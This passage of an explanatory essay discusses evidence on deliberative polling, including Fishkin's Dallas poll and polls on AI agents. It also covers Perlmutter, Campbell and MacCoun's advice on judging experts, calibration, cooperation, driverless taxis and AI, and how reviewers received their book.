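| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
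| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |

Both parties moved towards opposing the bonds, Democrats further than Republicans, so they did not simply meet in the middle. The largest shift among Republicans was on forcing undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to return legally, which fell from 79 to 40 per cent support. Bzdek, in *Can deliberation save democracy?*, reports that many of these Republicans had worried about crime and unpaid taxes, and that they heard evidence on both. Democrats turned against the bonds after considering their cost. In both cases a question of fact seems to explain much of the change.

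The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, the gap grew from 4.59 to 4.98, though the change was too small to rule out chance. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals, which had been less polarised.

People who had started at 0 or 10 moderated on all 26, but that is less impressive than it sounds, because someone at the end of a scale can move in only one direction. The control group faced the same limit, however, and the participants still moved significantly more on all 26.

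Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35, while the control group barely changed. Both ratings remained low, and it is unclear how much of the warming came from weighing arguments. In an experiment Mendelberg describes, small groups of Republicans and Democrats worked on the federal deficit. Taking turns to report their solutions reduced bias between the groups almost as much as full discussion did.

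### What lasted

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants and the control group again ten months later. The participants had moved much of the way back towards their original views, and once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, the effect on policy opinions had roughly disappeared.

Shortly before the 2020 election, the control group preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 3.8 points, while participants in the deliberation preferred him by 28.2. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the gap to a civic awakening. Participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. The researchers see no built-in party bias and say that another election could favour the other side.

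The researchers' figures leave much of the difference unexplained. A lead 24 points larger is equivalent to about 12 in every 100 voters switching from Trump to Biden. They estimate that the weekend's shift in policy views made a participant only about 2 per cent more likely to vote for Biden, or about 6 per cent in the politically moderate group where the effect was strongest. The other parts of the awakening helped explain whether people intended to vote, but not whether they intended to vote for Biden.

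Fishkin does not think the fading opinions defeat the purpose of a deliberative poll, which is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. People can be expected to forget some of those arguments once they go home. This is a fair answer for a government about to make a single decision, but a weaker one for a policy that needs public support for a decade, since even the people who recommended it may soon stop agreeing with it.

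### Deliberative polls on AI

In November 2025 Fishkin's laboratory held an online deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine or finance. They became open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

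These answers are more useful to a company than the news that half of voters think AI is moving too fast, because they describe conditions under which people would accept the technology. But the announcement gives no percentages from before and after the discussion and mentions no control group, so it is hard to say how much the discussion changed people's views. There is slightly more evidence from an earlier forum on chatbots, where the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that chatbot users and non-users started far apart on questions such as whether a chatbot may be offensive, but generally moved towards each other.

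The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab did use control groups in October 2025, when it polled people about the rules in a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions in areas such as work, housing and health care. Its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

Software also helps run the discussions. Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* (2026) describes an online moderator that limits each turn to 45 seconds and prompts quiet participants to speak. Fishkin hopes this will let far more people take part, and his team has already run an event with 1,000 people in 104 groups. Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern such discussions.

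### Like-minded groups

The best-known objection to deliberation is group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to hold more extreme views after discussing an issue together. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and two colleagues tested this with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs separately discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative on all three issues, and opinions within the groups varied less.

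Sunstein gives two reasons why like-minded groups become more extreme after discussion. Their members hear mostly arguments for one side, and they adjust their views to fit in with the people around them. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll works against both, because participants hear balanced arguments in mixed groups and give their final answers in private.

The Dallas results support this reply. They do not contradict the Colorado results, because the groups were different. Together, the results suggest that the makeup of a group matters more than whether its members talk. This counts against the idea that more political conversation of any kind will help, since most people talk politics with those who already agree with them.

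Random assignment does not guarantee a good mixture. Mendelberg cites evidence that contact can worsen conflict when one side is heavily outnumbered. If a minority makes up a tenth of the population, about 62 per cent of random groups of 13, the average size in Dallas, will include at most one of its members.

### Who takes part and who sets the agenda

Fishkin criticises citizens' assemblies for attracting people who already care about the subject. He told Peace Magazine that the organisers of the French climate assembly sent 350,000 text messages and ended up with 150 people willing to spend six months on climate change. He doubts they were typical. His own samples come from professional survey organisations, which can compare participants with the wider public.

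But people could decline the invitation to Dallas, so those who attended might have been unusually open to discussion. Fishkin and colleagues checked for this and found that participants matched the control group in their opinion of people who strongly disagreed with them. The two groups did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. These results make self-selection a smaller worry, although people may differ in ways that a questionnaire misses. The sample also excluded everyone who was not a registered voter, including the undocumented immigrants whose future the participants discussed.

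Organisers have more influence over the briefing material. Fishkin's safeguard is the advisory committee, whose members must agree that the briefing paper is balanced and accurate, even if they disagree with its arguments. Participants can also put their own questions to experts, and in Dallas more than 90 per cent strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. These checks should catch crude bias but are less likely to catch bias in the choice of proposals for the agenda.

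In Dallas, opinion moved to the left on four of the five subjects and to the right on the economy. These shifts could be due to a slanted briefing paper or to the evidence itself. Organisers could test for slant by giving half the groups a paper written by a rival committee and comparing the results.

The AI agents poll raises the same concern, because the laboratory ran it with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. Outside academics and non-profit organisations vetted the material, but the question for participants was how companies should develop and deploy agents. A participant who thought companies should not do so yet would have had less to support that view.

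### What officials do with the result

A deliberative poll does not bind anyone. In March 2026, TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reported a plan to replace the AI law that 52 Coloradans had discussed in a deliberative poll the previous October. The plan came from a group of business, education and consumer-rights advocates convened by the governor, who were free to disregard the poll participants' views.

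Companies have the same freedom and may find it easiest to welcome conclusions that suit them. Cohere's chief AI officer said the discussions of AI agents underlined the importance of the company's existing priorities.

Fishkin argues that a good poll gives politicians cover for difficult decisions, because they can point to a cross-section of the public that has studied the question. This helps politicians who already want to act, as the Texas regulators apparently did, but puts little pressure on those who do not. Making the results binding would create a different problem, since voters did not choose the participants and cannot remove them. A government could instead promise, before the poll begins, to publish a reply to each main finding and explain any decision to go against it.

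## Trust in experts, choices about new technology, and the reviews

People in a deliberative poll question experts who contradict one another, and then have to decide whom to believe. Patients and voters face the same problem without a moderator. Perlmutter, Campbell and MacCoun suggest watching how an expert argues. Perlmutter told McKinsey that experts worth relying on show the weak points of their own case, say how sure they are, and change their minds when they learn something new. At UNSW he said that people who claim 90 per cent confidence should expect to change their minds about one time in ten. He trusts a group's consensus more when its members seem to have weighed the difficulties than when they seem to be promoting a conclusion.

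These tests follow from the authors' view that scientists' authority comes from their method, not their pedigree. In an example Amsen retells from the book, a French laboratory claimed in 1988 that water keeps a "memory" of molecules it has been in contact with. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, sent a team that included the magician James Randi to rerun the experiment without anyone knowing which samples were which. The team could not repeat the result, and realised that the laboratory had ignored the many runs that did not work. Amsen concludes that people can spot a failure to allow for bias without being experts in the field.

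Randi was an expert in deception, though, and he got into the laboratory. Most people will never see a scientist's notebooks, so a doctorate or a university post is still a useful clue for them. Someone with such credentials is more likely to have learned the method and to have colleagues who check the work. The credentials should count for less once there is direct evidence of how the person reasons.

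People also favour experts who tell them what they hoped to hear. Perlmutter's remedy is blind analysis, a method from physics. He told Issues in Science and Technology that particle physicists had been stopping their search for errors as soon as they got the result they expected, so they began hiding the result from themselves until they had finished searching. Patients can do something similar by deciding which medical websites they trust before they look at what those sites recommend.

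An invented example shows how much this can help. Ten websites discuss an operation that a patient needs, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of wrongly advising against it. A patient who dreads surgery and keeps reading until a site advises against it has an 89 per cent chance of finding one. A patient who picks three sites in advance and follows the majority has a 10 per cent chance of getting the wrong advice. The benefit shrinks if the sites copy one another, and disappears if the reader already knows what each source will say, as most people do when they choose a newspaper to read about immigration.

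### Honest certainty and dishonest doubt

An honest expert can fail the authors' tests. An engineer who shouts that a bridge is about to collapse will not stop to list the weak points of the argument, and should not. Experts can also be confident, honest and wrong. Big Think gives the example of the physicist Lord Kelvin, who calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. But Kelvin showed his calculations, so later scientists could see what he had left out, and that openness matters more than a modest tone.

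Dishonest experts can fake doubt. Cigarette companies spent decades telling the public that nobody had proved the link between smoking and cancer. Perlmutter's test would expose them, because they doubted other people's evidence but never their own position. However, consultants who want to sell a town a dam would pass the test if they volunteered that their cost estimate could be off by 10 per cent but didn't mention the geological fault under the site. The town's best protection is to ask a rival engineer to list the weak points and compare that list with the consultants' own. A change of mind is also easy to fake, so it makes sense to ask what new evidence prompted it.

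A track record is harder to fake. If experts attach probabilities to their claims, other people can later check their calibration, the match between how confident they are and how often they turn out to be right. A common measure is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and someone who says "50 per cent" to everything scores 0.25. Here are three invented experts who each make 100 claims:

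| Expert | Confidence in each claim | Claims that were true | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and reliable | 95% | 95 | 0.05 |
| Modest in manner only | 70% | 50 | 0.29 |
| Calibrated but ill-informed | 60% | 60 | 0.24 |

The second expert sounds humbler than the first but does worse than someone who always says 50 per cent. The third is perfectly calibrated but hardly more useful than a coin toss, so people should want more than calibration from an expert. In practice, experts are hard to judge this way because few who speak on public questions have made a hundred claims that anyone can check.

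### What admitting doubt costs

MacCoun told Stanford Law School that he suspects many people do not want the kind of expert he recommends. They want an expert to take sides and be overconfident, partly because some problems are terrifying and an authority figure is reassuring. The book stresses how stating uncertainty benefits scientists. In a passage that Stanford Law School quotes, it says this lets them take pride in their work even though some of their statements will turn out to be mistaken. That is a good reason to state uncertainty, but scientists who do so may still lose their audience to someone who sounds surer.

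In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) report the best-known experiments on this. They ran five with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed when a figure was described as uncertain, but they trusted the figure and its source only slightly less. Most of the loss of trust came from expressing the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range. Scientists who write "between 3 and 5 per cent" therefore seem to risk little trust.

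These readers were judging facts and figures in the news with no rival offering a more confident answer, whereas politicians always have rivals. Perlmutter hopes that voters will one day choose between a politician who guarantees that a health-care plan will work and one who is 78 per cent confident and promises to keep examining the plan and fix what goes wrong. He wants them to pick the second, because the first is making it up. But voters can't check a figure of 78 per cent for a single plan, and a cynical politician could invent that too. Voters could more easily hold a politician to the promise to look for faults and fix them.

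People who change their minds in public can also face criticism. Tim Minchin, the comedian and composer who shared the UNSW stage with Perlmutter, described an Australian member of parliament, Kate Chaney, whom a newspaper attacked for flip-flopping. She replied that someone had given her new information. Minchin admired her reply, but said that people who come to agree with the other side may lose their friends.

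Trust in scientists has fallen since the start of the pandemic. Big Think cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in scientists dropped from 39 per cent in 2020 to 23 per cent about three years later. The share who thought science had done society mostly good fell from 73 per cent in 2019 to 57 per cent. Pew found a slight recovery in late 2024, when 76 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, up from 73 per cent a year earlier but well below the 87 per cent of April 2020.

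Some of this loss of confidence might be what the book recommends. Someone who moves from "a great deal" of confidence to "a fair amount" may have learned that scientists can be wrong. But the share of Americans with at least a fair amount fell from 87 to 73 per cent, a drop of about one American in seven. Campbell met someone at the far end of this scale, who warned him not to sit outside a café because the local power company had replaced the sun with an artificial one. He thinks that people like this see science as a kind of magic and wonder only whose side the magicians are on. As a remedy, he wants everyone to learn the basics of how scientists work.

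### Talking to people who disagree

Perlmutter and his co-authors want people to meet their opponents, and experts to list their own weak points, because people are bad at seeing their own mistakes. Campbell told Scientific American that he had been through hundreds of student applications and faculty searches without once noticing any bias in himself, but that he must sometimes have been biased. When Perlmutter meets opponents, he first wants them to show him where he might be wrong. The Berkeley students practise this, and the UCLA Faculty Association reports that their assignments include attempting difficult conversations with friends or family.

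Opponents can be useful even when they aren't friendly. The rival team in the supernova race was trying to beat Perlmutter's, and he recalls the discomfort of seeing its members arrive at the telescope as his own were leaving. He says the competition made everyone much more confident in the result. He adds that the two sides also need ways to engage with each other. The astronomers could do this because both teams were measuring the same thing and accepted the same kind of evidence. By contrast, two parties arguing about immigration may not even agree on what would count as being wrong.

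The book recommends an exercise people can do alone, called "consider the opposite", in which they imagine that one of their beliefs is false and look for reasons why it might be. A resident who is sure that driverless taxis would make a city safer could imagine that five years later the streets are more dangerous, perhaps because the taxis block ambulances or because people who used to take the bus now travel by car. The resident then knows which facts to look up. But the resident can check only the problems they think of, which is one reason MacCoun also wants people to join communities that will challenge them in a friendly way.

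MacCoun also recommends that everyone keep an "opinion budget". He told McKinsey that people have no reason to hold an opinion yet on a topic that is new to them, and that those who take a position too early end up arguing just to win. The drawback is that people who hold few opinions leave other questions to those who do not. An election covers every question at once, so voters who limit their opinions have to rely on someone else's judgment for most of them, and need the tests of expertise even more.

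### When only one side listens

The interviewer for Scientific American asked whether all this might seem "quaint", because conversation across political divides had become much harder since 2011. A tougher form of the objection is that people who admit doubt give an advantage to opponents who never do. If one party says its plan will probably work and the other guarantees success, the second can quote the first party's doubt in its advertisements.

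MacCoun answers that cooperation does not require everyone. He cites Axelrod, who studied games in which two players meet repeatedly and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. In a standard version, each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After each round there is a 90 per cent chance of another.

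In a population of cheats, players average 10 points a game. A few newcomers arrive who cooperate in the first round and then copy whatever the other player did last. They average 30 points against one another and 9 against a cheat. If *p* is the share of their games that they play with one another, they do better than the cheats when

30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10,

which is true once *p* passes about 5 per cent. This is the critical mass that MacCoun has in mind, and it is encouragingly small. But it depends on the newcomers' readiness to retaliate. Players who cooperate whatever happens get nothing from a cheat, and they need to play a third of their games with one another to keep up.

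The lesson for politics is to start by cooperating and to stop making concessions to people who exploit them. That is less generous than the authors' talk of listening may sound, although a person can keep listening after the concessions stop. The comparison is limited because Axelrod's cooperators keep the points they earn together, while citizens all live under the same laws. A group of reasonable people can have an excellent discussion, lose the vote, and still have to live under the laws they opposed.

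Perlmutter has more faith in ordinary citizens than in their leaders. He told Harvard Alumni's *Surprise–You Won a Nobel!* that after he spoke about polarization at a class reunion, some of his classmates met by teleconference every month for years. The story is encouraging, but they were volunteers who had attended the same university.

The book's case is stronger when it rests on self-interest. People who go into an argument looking for their own mistakes can gain from it even if the other side only wants to win. A hostile campaigner who finds a real flaw in a safety plan helps its designers. Invented flaws don't help, because the designers may spend weeks checking a story that took an afternoon to make up. Campbell warns that the alternative to talking is coercion, and when one opponent argues this way, that is a reason to keep the conversation open to everyone else.

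### Driverless taxis and AI

New technologies combine these problems, because the experts are often selling the product and there is little track record to check. In his most practical remarks on the subject, Perlmutter treats AI as a form of automation. He told Issues in Science and Technology that people have not always engineered automation for safety as they would a car's brakes. He wants them to ask how it could go wrong, how they would know, and which fail-safes and fallbacks they have.

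A city could put these questions to a company that wants to run driverless taxis. Suppose the company's cars have covered 50 million miles without killing anyone. In the United States, crashes kill a little more than one person for every 100 million miles of driving. If the rate were exactly one, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 61 per cent chance of covering 50 million miles without a death. The company would need about 300 million miles without a death before the city could be 95 per cent confident that its cars were safer. An honest expert would say so and suggest tracking something more frequent, such as crashes that cause injuries. The city could then license a small fleet and decide in advance at what injury rate it would take the cars off the road. Residents as well as engineers should help choose that rate, because the choice is partly a judgment about values.

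This approach works for taxis because the city can recall them, but nobody can recall an AI model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The model therefore has to be checked before its release, when there is the least evidence about it.

Neither the book's authors nor its reviewers mention a specific policy on AI in it. MacCoun told McKinsey that AI was one of the "daunting technological problems" that people can pull together to solve, but he didn't elaborate. Perlmutter's statements since the book came out in March 2024 are mostly about research and teaching. In May 2024 he was one of 24 authors of an editorial, Blau, Cerf and colleagues' *Protecting Scientific Integrity in an Age of Generative AI*. They asked scientists to disclose their use of AI, verify what it produces, document AI-generated data, attend to ethics and fairness, and keep the technology under continuous oversight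 with the public involved. They also proposed a Strategic Council on the Responsible Use of AI in Science to provide guidance, according to Korsen's *Human Accountability and Responsibility Needed to Protect Scientific Integrity* (2024). The last of the five principles comes closest to the book's social argument, but the proposal is about how scientists use AI, not what governments should allow.

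Perlmutter has had students examine essays written by ChatGPT to find where the reasoning falls short of scientific thinking, as he explained in Times Higher Education's *Saul Perlmutter* (2024). Chatbots have become much better at reasoning since then, so students now have to look harder for the faults. He discussed AI again in December 2025, on a podcast episode that Norges Bank Investment Management's *Saul Perlmutter* presents as a conversation about doubt, humility and disagreement. Khan (2025) reports in *Nobel Laureate Discusses Artificial Intelligence's Role in Critical Thinking Education* that Perlmutter thinks current systems are very good at sounding overconfident and that users may accept an answer because it is there on the screen. He asks his students to work out how AI could help them use each of the course's 24 concepts, and how each concept could help them tell when AI is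 misleading them.

Briefly's *A Nobel Prize-winning physicist explains how to use AI*, which summarises a Business Insider article, reports that Perlmutter thinks AI's biggest danger is that people will think they understand something when they do not. This danger also applies to public decisions, although he has not drawn the connection himself. A councillor who reads a fluent summary of a flood report may vote with more confidence than one who struggled through the report and noticed its gaps.

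AI also makes a modest manner a less reliable sign of honesty. A company can train a chatbot to add "I may be wrong" to its answers without making them any more accurate. In 2024 Campbell criticized programs such as ChatGPT for not giving sources, but conceded that most people can't remember the evidence for half of what they know either. Many chatbots now attach links, but a link helps only if someone opens it and checks that the page supports the claim. For a council that relies on a chatbot, a record of the chatbot's answers to questions people have already settled would be more useful than disclaimers or links.

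Perlmutter has noticed that his fellow cosmologists share software so successfully that many of them now use the same programs. This makes bugs much harder to find, because there are no competing programs to compare. Similarly, if every town asked the same AI system about its flood defences, they could all make the same mistake.

### What the reviewers thought

Reviewers mostly liked the book as a guide for individuals, though they disagreed about how hard it is. Publishers Weekly called it "solid if elementary" and found its treatment of confirmation bias and anecdotes familiar. Kirkus Reviews thought it offered many useful lessons but was not easy to read. Both can be right, depending on how much the reader already knows. The authors invite readers to skim chapters on familiar ideas, and Amsen, who reviewed the book for *Physics World*, asked where that leaves someone for whom most of the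 book is new. She also found it difficult to stay focused because many of the examples are short and never come up again.

Kirkus reports that the authors admit the methods are not easy and say that practice helps. The Berkeley students practice through games, exercises and discussion with other people, but someone reading alone has to arrange their own practice. *Third millenium thinking* (Webb, 2026), written for the *Berkeley Science Review*, gives one sign that a reader can do this. Webb, a graduate student in biology, began estimating her confidence in things she had just said, and discovered a habit of repeating interesting stories without checking important details.

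The social half of the book divided the reviewers more. Publishers Weekly found deliberative polling more intriguing than the advice on reading research. Amsen said that the book did not fall into place until its last few chapters, which cover groups, and wished she had seen this bigger picture earlier. MacCoun's view that habits of community matter as much as individual ones supports her complaint, because a reader who gives up halfway will have missed most of the community habits. In the sentence quoted on Hachette's page for the book, The Wall Street Journal was more cautious about society than about individuals, calling the strategies "very likely" to help people with decisions in their lives but saying only that they "have the potential" to improve thinking about today's pressing challenges.

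Webb makes the most serious criticism, which is that the book succeeds for individuals but leaves how a society can decide together "largely unaddressed". People differ too much, in what they think and in the information they receive, for one approach to suit them all. Mistrust of science also hinders the spread of the book's methods, and she believes that overcoming it would take huge changes in how scientists communicate and how society views new technologies. She concedes that this may be beyond the book's scope.

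"Largely unaddressed" is too harsh for a book with chapters on crowds, values, deliberation and trust. Her review does not discuss deliberative polling, a specific proposal that has been tested in trials. But she is right that the proposal needs someone with power to adopt it, since readers cannot convene a random sample of the country or make a government listen to it. Perlmutter nearly conceded this when he told Scientific American that society has yet to find ways to empower such conversations.

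Perlmutter's own plan for reaching a whole society is education. He told the UNSW audience that he hopes schools worldwide will teach these ideas as standard within 15 or 20 years, a hope he called "quixotic". Webb, by contrast, wants a reliable way of making decisions "and fast".
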